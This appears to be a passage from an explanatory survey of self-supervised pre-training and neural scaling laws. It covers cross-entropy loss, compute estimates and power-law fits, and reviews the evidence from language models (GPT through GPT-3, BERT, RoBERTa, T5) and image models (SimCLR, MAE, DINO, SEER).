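# Scaling and self-supervised pre-training in vision and language: the evidence behind foundation models

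## Learning from unlabelled data, and what it means to scale it

In self-supervised pre-training, a neural network first learns from a very large body of raw data, such as web pages or photographs, that nobody has labelled. Developers then adapt the model to particular jobs, such as translation or sorting medical scans. The leading language models and many image models begin this way. Scaling such a model means increasing its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Companies pay for this largely because researchers have repeatedly found that as these three quantities grow, the model's prediction errors shrink along a smooth curve, which developers can estimate in advance by training a set of small models. The evidence for this pattern is strongest for text and more mixed for images. In both cases, it is still unclear how closely smaller prediction errors correspond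 to greater ability.

### Why labels were the bottleneck

Supervised learning, the ordinary kind of machine learning, needs training examples labelled with the right answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) uses the standard example of a program that tells cats from dogs. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel), and the program needs a function that turns them into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. Someone has to label every training picture with the right digit. A loss function measures how far the program's outputs are from those labels, and training adjusts the program's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in small steps to reduce the loss. The developers then test the program on pictures they held back, because it could get every training picture right by memorising the answers.

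Photographs cost almost nothing, but labels are expensive because a person has to look at each picture, and if the picture is an X-ray, that person has to be a doctor. Researchers had long reduced the need for new labels by training a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reusing it for other tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) points out that the cost of annotation limited this approach in practice. Labels also carry little information. The label "cat" is a single digit attached to an image made of 30,000 numbers, and training on it doesn't reward the network for detecting the sofa the cat is sitting on.

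Self-supervised learning gets its correct answers from the data itself. Developers remove or scramble part of each example and train the network to restore it. This exercise is called a pretext task because its purpose is what the network learns by doing it. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate it with the fragment "I like ___ sprouts". The network receives the fragment and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Suppose it gives "Brussels" 2%. The original sentence supplies the correct answer, so no annotator is needed, and the training step adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. Over billions of such blanks, the network can keep improving only by learning a good deal of grammar and many facts.

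The same method works on the photograph of the cat. Converting it to greyscale leaves 10,000 brightness values, from which the network learns to output the original 30,000 colour values. The loss is the gap between its output and the true colours. To do this well, the network has to stop the green of the lawn at the edge of the cat. Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) note in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* that colourisation depends on recognising objects and their boundaries, which is why early researchers could use such networks to outline objects.

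Self-supervised methods dominated the first years of deep learning, around 2006, and then lost ground for about a decade while labelled datasets grew. When they returned, they used far more data. Balestriero and colleagues cite the example of SEER, an image model trained on a billion pictures.

### Predicting text

Most language models are trained on one of two pretext tasks. The sprouts exercise is an example of masked prediction, in which the network receives the words on both sides of the gap. Google's BERT (2018) is the best-known model trained this way. In next-token prediction, also called autoregressive modelling, the network receives only the preceding text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. OpenAI's GPT models learn this way. The method is simple, and the resulting network can also write, by appending one prediction after another.

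For a text of D tokens, the loss in next-token prediction is

$$L = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gave to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. The quantity above is called cross-entropy. In general, cross-entropy compares two probability distributions, but in a real text the correct distribution puts 1 on the actual next token and 0 on every other. Every term but one then drops out, leaving minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token (Vassar course slides, 2025). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

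Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In Raschka's example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.25 to every correct token has a loss of log 4, about 1.39 nats, and a perplexity of 4. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. During pre-training, the loss falls from a starting point near that of a model that assigns equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. For the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, such a model has a loss of 10.8 nats and a perplexity of 50,257.

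The number can also be read as a measure of compression. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store under an ideal code, so a model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) therefore describes pre-training as training a compressor on a very large corpus.

A loss of 2.5 nats per token under one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) is not comparable with 2.5 under another, because different tokenizers turn the same page into different sets of targets. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text partly fixes this. Perplexity also does not directly measure factual accuracy, reasoning or the quality of a finished answer, as Raschka stresses.

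### Learning from images

Masking carries over to pictures easily enough, but researchers who work on images have had at least as much success with objectives that never ask for a missing pixel. The main families differ in what the network has to match:

- Contrastive methods such as SimCLR train a network to produce similar internal descriptions of two altered copies of one photograph, and dissimilar descriptions of different photographs.
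- Self-distillation methods such as DINO train a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher", whose parameters are a running average of the student's own, when the two receive different crops of the same picture.
- Masked reconstruction methods such as MAE hide patches of an image and train the network to fill them in.

The internal descriptions are lists of numbers, usually called features or representations, and they are what a developer wants from such a model.

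This variety makes scale harder to study. Language models of different sizes can be compared by their loss as long as the tokenizer and the test text stay the same. A contrastive loss depends on how many other photographs enter each comparison, and a self-distillation loss depends on a teacher that changes throughout training, so neither is a good measure for comparing small and large models. Studies of these methods therefore rely much more on tests after training.

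### Testing a pre-trained model

Researchers test a pre-trained model on a downstream task, such as naming the object in a photograph or answering questions about a passage. These tests differ in how much of the model the researchers may change.

Fine-tuning continues training on labelled examples of the task, typically updating every parameter. This usually gives the best score, but the score reflects both pre-training and the extra training. A linear probe is a stricter test of what the model learned in pre-training. The tester freezes the model and trains only a linear classifier, in effect a weighted sum for each category, on the features the model produces from labelled examples. Because such a simple classifier can do little on its own, a high score means that the features already contained the distinction in an accessible form.

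The choice between linear probing and fine-tuning can change which method looks better. Scardecchia (2025) reports in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* that reconstruction methods usually need full fine-tuning to compete with contrastive and self-distillation methods, whereas the features of DINOv2, a successor to DINO, perform well with the model frozen. Comparisons that use only linear probes will therefore tend to disadvantage masked reconstruction.

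Zero-shot and few-shot tests leave the model's parameters unchanged. The tester describes the task in a prompt, with no worked examples (zero-shot) or a handful (few-shot), and scores the reply. A language model can take such a prompt directly, but an image model first needs some link to language, so zero-shot results for images come mostly from models such as CLIP, which are trained on images paired with captions.

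### Size, data and compute

Three quantities describe the scale of a training run. N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens the model processes in training, and C the compute, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs: single additions or multiplications. A simple estimate ties them together:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Kaplan and colleagues derive an estimate of about 6N operations per token for training a transformer, the network design that nearly all of these models share, where N is the number of parameters. In the forward pass, which processes the token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how a change in each parameter would affect the loss. This takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass, adding 4N. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on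 a single pass through 23 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 1.5 billion × 23 billion, or 2 × 10²⁰, operations.

The formula is an approximation. It leaves out a part of the computation that grows with the length of the passage, though this part is small for wide networks and short passages. Kaplan and colleagues also exclude from N the table that converts tokens into numbers, because their curves were cleaner without it; other studies include it. The formula also assumes a dense model, in which every parameter acts on every token. It still shows that, at a fixed C, doubling the size of the model halves the data it can process.

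### The power law and its floor

The central finding about scale is that loss follows a power law, so increasing compute by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. This relationship is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent for compute at about −0.05 in their language models, using the best model size for each compute budget. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or about 0.89, a drop of about 11%.

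Suppose the loss starts at 3.00 nats. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by 11%, so the first increase lowers it to 2.67 and the second to 2.38. The first drop reduces perplexity from 20 to about 14.5. Halving the original loss would take 2²⁰ times as much compute, or roughly a million times.

A pure power law would eventually reach a loss of almost zero, which can't be right for text, since no predictor could be sure of the name a novelist is about to give a character. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, therefore fitted their curves with a constant added:

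$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where x stands for N, D or C, and x₀ and α are constants that come from the fit. The second term shrinks with scale. The first, the irreducible loss, stays where it is. Henighan and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability that belongs to the text or image itself, and the shrinking term as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) puts the same point formally: the floor is the loss of the best possible predictor, and no increase in N or D moves it.

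An irreducible floor on the loss reduces the gain from extra compute. If 1.50 of the 3.00 nats were irreducible and the exponent stayed at −0.05, ten times the compute would remove 11% of the other 1.50 nats, and the total would fall by 5%, to 2.84. Researchers can't observe the floor directly, so they extrapolate it from the bend in the loss curve. Over the range that Henighan and colleagues could examine, the curve for language bent too little to give a meaningful estimate.

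### The term "foundation model"

Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University, coined "foundation model" in 2021 for any model that learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, and that developers can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. They rejected "language model" as too narrow and "general-purpose model" because it did not convey that such a model is unfinished. The model does little until someone adapts it, and any flaw in it passes to everything built on it.

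The group argued that transfer learning, which reuses what a network learned on one task for another, made foundation models possible, but that "scale is what makes them powerful". They attributed this scale to faster hardware, the transformer and much more training data. Their main example was GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 could take on a new task from a prompt alone, an ability that, they wrote, nobody had specifically trained for or anticipated.

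The power law's smooth curve for loss lets a developer forecast how well a larger model will predict text, yet GPT-3 had an ability that surprised people. These are compatible if the predictability that justifies the spending applies to the loss. Claiming that abilities are also predictable requires separate evidence.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A landmark model such as GPT-3 shows that a given training recipe, at a given size, can reach a given result. It is poor evidence about what caused that result, because a new flagship model usually differs from the previous one in its data and training methods as well as its size.

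Researchers address that weakness with controlled sweeps, in which they train many models that differ in only one or two factors and fit a curve to the results. Kaplan and colleagues varied model size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They also changed the network's proportions while holding its size constant, and found that the loss changed by only a few percent, which they could not have learned from a single large model. But any prediction beyond the largest run in a sweep is an extrapolation, and the fit depends on researchers' choices. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed scaling studies and found that they disagree on questions as basic as the best ratio of tokens to parameters; the choice of equation, training set-up and optimisation method can each change the answer.

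Theory can give a reason to trust or doubt the extrapolation. For example, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) splits the loss according to how much each additional token of context helps, and works from the statistics of text towards the curve. Such a theory is most convincing when it predicts an exponent before anyone has fitted one. Reproducing the shape of the curve is weak evidence, because many different assumptions lead to some kind of power law.

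Finally, some evidence comes from the records of the largest developers, whose budgets no outside researcher can match. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse the losses of 13 OpenAI models on one fixed set of the company's own code, which the models had not trained on. They find that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, which no sweep could have established. But the chart plots loss against release date, so readers cannot use it to separate the effect of size from that of better data or better methods. Pre-training loss also doesn't reflect everything that goes into a finished product. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve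 science problems, write code and act as assistants.

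## The language models that made the case, 2018–2020

Six language models did most to persuade researchers that pre-training on unlabelled text works, and that it works better in larger models: OpenAI's GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, Google's BERT and T5, and Facebook's RoBERTa. Their developers presented them mainly as systems that beat earlier benchmark scores. Much of the evidence about scale comes from side experiments in the same papers, where the developers changed one part of the model or training setup and kept most of the rest the same.

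### Word vectors, ELMo and GPT

Until 2018, most language systems used pre-training for little more than word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. But each word has only one vector, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Every system therefore needed further layers, designed for its task and trained on labeled data, to interpret whole sentences.

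ELMo made each word's vector depend on the sentence around it. Its developers trained two recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, on about a billion words. One network ran left to right and the other right to left, and their internal states became input to existing systems. According to *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), adding ELMo improved on the best previous result in every task tested, with up to 20% fewer errors. Developers still had to design the rest of each system by hand.

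GPT made most of that design work unnecessary. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a transformer of about 117 million parameters to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned the whole network on each task, adding little more than an output layer, and beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. In their most informative experiment, they trained the same network directly on the labelled tasks, without pre-training, and the average score over eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9. This is good evidence for pre-training but not for scale, because they tested only one size of GPT.

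### BERT and the effect of size

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a transformer to predict masked tokens, which made up 15% of each passage, and to tell whether one stretch of text followed another in the original text. They trained it on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. On GLUE, a set of language tests, GPT averaged 75.1, BERT-base (110 million parameters) averaged 79.6, and BERT-large (340 million) averaged 82.1.

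BERT-base is about the size of GPT, but comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of using context from both sides. BERT also had four times as much text, four times as many words in each training step, and a learning rate tuned separately for each task. Devlin and colleagues therefore trained a version of BERT-base on BERT's training text with GPT's left-to-right objective. On SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, the score fell from 88.5 to 77.8. On MNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another, the score fell less, from 84.4 to 82.1. Devlin and colleagues concluded that the new objectives explained most of BERT's advantage.

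They also trained BERT at several sizes with the same text and procedure. Five of those models differ only in depth and width, along with the number of attention heads that goes with the width:

| Layers | Width | Perplexity on held-out text | MNLI accuracy | MRPC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 5.84 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| 6 | 768 | 4.68 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| 12 | 768 | 3.99 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 3.54 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
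| 24 | 1,024 | 3.23 | 86.6 | 87.8 |

The larger models did better even on MRPC, a test in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, with only about 3,600 labelled pairs for fine-tuning. This was surprising because a model with hundreds of millions of parameters might easily have memorised so few examples, and earlier studies had found mixed results or no further gain from enlarging a pre-trained network. However, a bigger model also uses more compute for every token, so the table doesn't show whether a small model would catch up if it trained for longer.

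### RoBERTa: the same design, trained for longer

By mid-2019 several teams had beaten BERT and attributed the improvement to their new methods. XLNet, the strongest of these models, predicts words in varying orders, but its developers had also trained it on nearly ten times as much text as BERT. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT-large's architecture and masked-word objective and focused on how the model was trained.

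Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa, which used BERT's design, scored 89.0 on MNLI when trained on BERT's original 16 gigabytes of text, against 86.6 for BERT-large. With 160 gigabytes it reached 89.3, and with five times as many training steps it reached 90.2, above XLNet's 89.8. Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained". Their results raised the possibility that much of XLNet's lead over BERT came from more text and longer training rather than from its objective.

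RoBERTa changed several things at once, though. Its largest single gain came on BERT's original text, before the team added any data, but that run already processed about three times as many sequences as BERT. The sequences were also longer, at up to 512 tokens throughout, whereas BERT's developers used 128 tokens for the first 90% of training. The team had also changed the masking, batch size and vocabulary. The later steps changed one thing at a time. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions with no answer, training on ten times as much text for the same number of steps added 0.4 points, and training for five times as many steps then added 1.7. Longer training did more than extra text alone, although the extra text may have made longer training worthwhile, since the model saw each passage fewer times.

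Liu and colleagues also dropped BERT's second objective, which trained the model to judge whether two stretches of text belong together. Devlin and colleagues had found that removing it hurt performance, but in the RoBERTa experiments removing it made no difference or helped slightly. The BERT team may have removed the objective but kept feeding the model pairs of text segments, which could explain the different results. If so, removing one part of a set-up can give a misleading result when another part that was there only to support it is left in place.

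### T5: how to spend four times the compute

In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues took up the question that BERT's size table had left open. Their model, T5, takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. For example, given "translate English to German: That is good.", it should produce "Das ist gut." In pre-training, it restores missing spans of text from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages of about 750 gigabytes.

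The team started with a 220-million-parameter model trained on 34 billion tokens and asked how to use four times the compute. SuperGLUE, in the table below, is a harder successor to GLUE, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Use of the compute | GLUE | SuperGLUE | English to German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.3 | 71.4 | 27.0 |
| Same size, 4 times the steps | 85.3 | 74.7 | 27.1 |
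| Twice the size, twice the steps | 86.2 | 77.2 | 27.5 |
| 4 times the size, same steps | 85.9 | 78.0 | 27.5 |
| Four separate models, averaged | 84.8 | 71.7 | 28.1 |

Because every row but the first has the same budget, this table is much better evidence for size than BERT's. The small model did not catch up with the larger ones when it trained for longer. Doubling both size and steps worked about as well as putting everything into size. The gap of 0.3 points on GLUE could be chance, since ten repeat runs of the starting model had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on GLUE and 0.4 on SuperGLUE. For translation into German, averaging the outputs of four ordinary models worked better than building one big model.

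Raffel and colleagues then trained five sizes of T5 on about a trillion tokens each. The SuperGLUE score rose from 63.3 for the smallest model, with 60 million parameters, to 88.9 for the largest, with 11 billion, just short of the human score of 89.8. The largest model also set records on 18 of 24 tasks, but none of these were in translation. It scored 28.1 on English to Romanian, compared with 28.0 for the model with 220 million parameters and 38.5 for the best existing system. The team suspected that pre-training only on English text was partly to blame. If so, a larger model would not have made up for the lack of other languages in the training data.

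"Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer", the paper that introduced T5, also measured how much of the model's success came from factors other than scale. It compared the starting model, trained on the full trillion tokens, with a T5 model of the same size that was trained on as many tokens with an improved recipe. On SQuAD, about thirty times as much pre-training raised the starting model's score from 80.9 to 83.0, and the improved recipe added slightly more, raising it to 85.4. Because the recipe also mixed labelled tasks into pre-training, the final T5 models are not a pure test of self-supervised learning.

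### From fine-tuning to prompting

All of these results depended on fine-tuning with thousands of labelled examples for each task, whereas GPT-2 used none. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained four models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next token in 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They reasoned that the web already contains many examples of tasks being done. An article may quote a French sentence and then translate it, and a model that predicts such text well has to be able to translate. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue.

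GPT-2 did well on some tasks and poorly on others. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, accuracy rose with each increase in model size, from 46.0% to 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2%. The previous best was 59.2%. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a document, GPT-2 scored 55, compared with about 89 for people, and matched or beat three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. But its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. The largest model answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, and the smallest answered no more than 1%. The team described these abilities as far from usable in practice.

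Model size matters more when there is no fine-tuning to make up for a weak model. Fine-tuned on labelled examples, BERT's three-layer version scored less than nine points below BERT-large on MNLI. Without such examples, a model has to rely on what it learned in pre-training, and a small model may be useless at a task that a large one can do, though poorly. Prompting also makes a far more expensive model easier to justify. If one model can take on new tasks from a few lines of instructions, its owner can spread the cost of training over all of them.

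In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used GPT-3 to test whether larger models are better at picking up a task from a prompt. Kaplan and colleagues had just found that loss falls smoothly with scale, and the GPT-3 team reasoned that this ability might improve in the same way. They trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. In the few-shot tests, the prompt usually held between 10 and 100 worked examples.

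Accuracy averaged over 42 benchmarks rose with model size whether the prompt contained many examples, one or none. It rose fastest with many examples, so larger models gained more from the same examples. Brown and colleagues warned against treating this average as a rigorous benchmark. They also trained no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the last part of the curve, which covers a more than 13-fold increase in size, depends on a single training run.

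The largest model answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. With many examples, it matched or beat every fine-tuned system that also answered without looking anything up. On CoQA, it scored 81.5 with no examples, compared with 55 for GPT-2. It still did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0 as tests where fine-tuned systems remained ahead.

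Many researchers took GPT-3 as proof of what scale can do. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, records that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came "merely from scaling model and training data size". Several expected much larger models to continue the trend.

### What changed between the models

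"Merely from scaling" still covers several changes at once. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls GPT-2 a direct scale-up of GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. Nobody can tell from that comparison which of the two mattered more. The same is true of the whole series:

| Model | Largest version (parameters) | Training text | Tokens processed | Objective |
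|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 117 million | 7,000 books | about 33 billion | next token |
| BERT | 340 million | 16 GB, books and Wikipedia | about 137 billion | masked tokens, sentence pairs |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB, web pages | not given | next token |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 160 GB, mixed | about 2.2 trillion | masked tokens |
| T5 | 11 billion | 750 GB, web pages | about 1 trillion | missing spans, labelled tasks |
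| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 570 GB, mostly web pages | 300 billion | next token |

Each model in the table differs from the one above it in more than one column. By the 6ND estimate, GPT-3 took about 14,000 times as much compute as GPT, but calling that increase "scale" doesn't tell a developer whether more parameters or more data improved the results. RoBERTa processed seven times as many tokens as GPT-3 with about a five-hundredth of the parameters, and later work found that GPT-3 was too large for the amount of data it was trained on.

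The comparisons within each paper are therefore better evidence than the record scores. BERT's size table and the comparisons of four GPT-2 models and eight GPT-3 models each vary model size while keeping the training text fixed, and in all three, larger models do better on most of the tests reported. T5's table holds compute fixed as well. But Raffel and colleagues changed one part of their set-up at a time, and they acknowledged that this could miss combinations, such as an objective that helps only in a larger model.

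### Higher scores without understanding?

Sceptics objected that bigger models were scoring higher on benchmarks without understanding language any better. Brown and colleagues largely agreed about fine-tuned models. They wrote that a large model trained on a narrow dataset has ample capacity to exploit accidental patterns in it, so a human-level score may exaggerate the model's real ability. T5's results gave some reason for suspicion. The model beat people by a wide margin on two reading tests, which led its developers to suggest that the scoring might favour machines, but it fell short of the perfect human scores on two tests of common sense. GPT-2 often answered "who" questions with any name from the document, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

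Prompting provided the best reply to the objection that models score well by learning the quirks of a benchmark's training set. A prompted model that has never trained on those examples can't have learned their quirks, and scores still rose with size. GPT-3 could also do tasks that its developers had chosen because they were unlikely to appear on the web, such as unscrambling words or using an invented word after seeing one definition. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 teams both checked whether test questions had leaked into the training text. When Radford and colleagues removed every LAMBADA passage that overlapped with GPT-2's training text, the model's accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

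This is good evidence against the claim that the gains came from flaws in the benchmarks. It doesn't show that GPT-3 understands language, and Brown and colleagues did not claim that it did. They left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one it had already encountered in training.

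## The image models that made the case, 2017–2025

By 2020, the leading language models learned mainly from plain text, while most of the strongest image models still learned from labels. Image researchers had first scaled up training by finding cheaper labels, and their experiments gave early evidence that training on more images produces better models. Models trained on images alone caught up only around 2023, after their developers worked out which images to use. In still larger models, long training damaged the features that capture fine detail.

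### Cheap labels at scale

ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2017 most researchers still pre-trained on it, although their networks had grown much larger. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues instead used JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million web images. An algorithm had labelled the images from web signals and user feedback, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong, with errors such as confusing tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses.

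The team trained one network design on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full set, then tested how well each version located objects in photographs. Performance rose with the logarithm of the data, so each tripling of the images added roughly the same number of points. Larger networks gained more from the data. Adding more categories made little difference. With 30 million images, the network scored 31.9 when trained on 18,000 categories and 31.2 when trained on about 1,000. Each network made four passes through its own subset, so those with more images also trained for more steps, which may account for part of the rise.

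Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram pictures. Hashtags are rough labels because people add them to help others find their pictures. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) points out that #cat describes the picture but #repost does not. After fine-tuning, the largest network, with 829 million parameters, named the right ImageNet category for 85.4% of test photographs, compared with 79.8% for training on ImageNet alone.

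Accuracy again rose by a roughly fixed amount each time the data grew by a given factor, and it rose faster in larger networks. The gains weakened between 1 billion and 3.5 billion images, even on tests with plenty of room to improve. A set of 1,500 hashtags that matched ImageNet's categories worked best on ImageNet, while a broader set of 17,000 worked better for telling bird species apart.

### Contrastive learning: SimCLR

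Contrastive learning replaces the label with a matching exercise. Its best-known form is SimCLR, from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. One training step works like this:

1. Take N photographs and make two altered copies of each by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring.
2. Pass all 2N copies through the network, which turns each into a list of features.
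3. Pass the features through a small extra network, the projection head, to get a shorter list, z. Developers discard this head after training.
4. Adjust both networks so that each copy's list is closest to its partner's.

For two copies i and j of the same photograph, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability the network gives to the correct partner among all the other copies, so the loss is the same cross-entropy as in next-token prediction, with pictures in place of words.

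Suppose τ is 0.5 and a copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to every other copy. A batch of two photographs gives two wrong candidates and a loss of 0.34. A batch of 8,192, the largest that Chen and colleagues tried, gives 16,382 wrong candidates and a loss of 8.1, although the features are no worse.

The alterations have to be strong. Two crops of one photograph usually share a range of colours, so a network can match them by colour and learn little about the objects. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut. Making the distortion eight times stronger raised SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of a network trained on labels from 77.0% to 75.7%.

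A network can also get better at the matching exercise while its features get worse. When Chen and colleagues stopped scaling the lists to equal length, the network found the right partner 92% of the time, up from 88%, but its linear-probe accuracy fell from 64.4% to 57.0%.

SimCLR's accuracy rose with model size. On a linear probe, it reached 69.3% with 24 million parameters, 74.2% with 94 million, and 76.5% with 375 million. The largest model matched a 24-million-parameter network trained on ImageNet's labels, so SimCLR needed about 16 times as many parameters to reach the same accuracy with label-free pre-training.

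### Predicting pixels: iGPT and MAE

The most direct way to apply GPT's method to images is to predict one pixel after another, as OpenAI did in 2020 with iGPT. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels makes a sequence of about 50,000, which was far too long for a transformer at the time, so OpenAI shrank its images to 64 by 64 or smaller. The largest iGPT had 6.8 billion parameters and trained on ImageNet and other web images. It reached 72.0% on a linear probe, below the SimCLR model with 375 million parameters. Researchers have since returned to next-pixel prediction with more compute.

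Masked reconstruction turned out to need much less computation. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each photograph into 196 square patches and hid 75% of them at random. Their model, MAE, has a large encoder that processes only the visible patches and a small decoder that predicts the missing pixels from the encoder's output and placeholders for the hidden patches. Because the encoder processes only a quarter of each picture, training is about three times faster. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and true pixel values in the hidden patches. After training, developers keep only the encoder.

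BERT hides only 15% of its tokens, but Kaiming He and colleagues argue that images need a higher share hidden because neighbouring patches are so alike that a network can fill a small gap by extending the surrounding colours and lines. Linear-probe accuracy was 73.5% with 75% of the patches hidden, and as low as 54.6% with other proportions. Keeping one patch in every four on a regular grid, instead of at random, made the task easier but, as with SimCLR, produced worse features. The loss was lower and the restored pictures were sharper, but linear-probe accuracy fell to 66.0%.

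MAE depends much less on altered copies. With no random cropping or flipping, it still reached 84.0% after fine-tuning, compared with 84.9% for the standard version and 82.5% without pre-training. Pre-training also helped larger models more, adding 1.3 points to a "Base" transformer, 3.3 to a "Large" one and 3.8 to a "Huge" one of about 630 million parameters. The Huge model reached 87.8% when fine-tuned on larger images, a record for methods that used only ImageNet images.

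MAE improves sharply with even a little fine-tuning. Retraining just the last of the Large model's 24 blocks raised its accuracy to 81.0%, from 73.5% with a linear probe. Kaiming He and colleagues conclude that the features contain useful information that a linear probe can't extract because it only takes a weighted sum of them.

### A student and a teacher: DINO

DINO, published in 2021, needs neither wrong candidates nor missing pixels. Scardecchia sets out the procedure. From each photograph, the training program takes two large crops and several small ones. The student network processes all of them, and the teacher, a running average of the student, processes only the large ones. Each network turns its output into probabilities over a fixed set of categories that have no names and that nobody chose. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for a different crop, with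 the loss

$$L = -\sum_{k} p_t(k) \log p_s(k)$$

where p_t and p_s are the probabilities that teacher and student give to category k. To match the teacher's output for a whole dog when the input shows only an ear, the student has to learn features that connect the two.

The danger is collapse, in which both networks produce the same output for every image and so match perfectly. DINO prevents this with two adjustments to the teacher's output. Centring subtracts a running average so that no single category can dominate for every image. Sharpening makes the probabilities more extreme so that they can't all become equal.

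In 2023 Meta released a larger successor, *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023). It adds a masking task in which some patches of a picture are hidden from the student, which is trained to match the teacher's features for those patches and so doesn't have to predict the exact colour of each pixel. DINOv2 has 1.1 billion parameters, and most of the work of scaling it went into making training faster and more stable and into choosing the pictures.

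### Random pictures or chosen ones

A method that needs no labels should be able to learn from any picture. Facebook tested this with SEER, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that Goyal, Caron and colleagues introduced in *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021). They trained it on a billion random Instagram pictures, without filtering them or removing duplicates. SEER learns by assigning crops of pictures to clusters and predicting one crop's cluster from another crop of the same picture. After fine-tuning, it reached 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet, one percentage point above the best earlier self-supervised model. The developers later enlarged it to 10 billion parameters, and *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) reports that accuracy at identifying species kept rising with model size.

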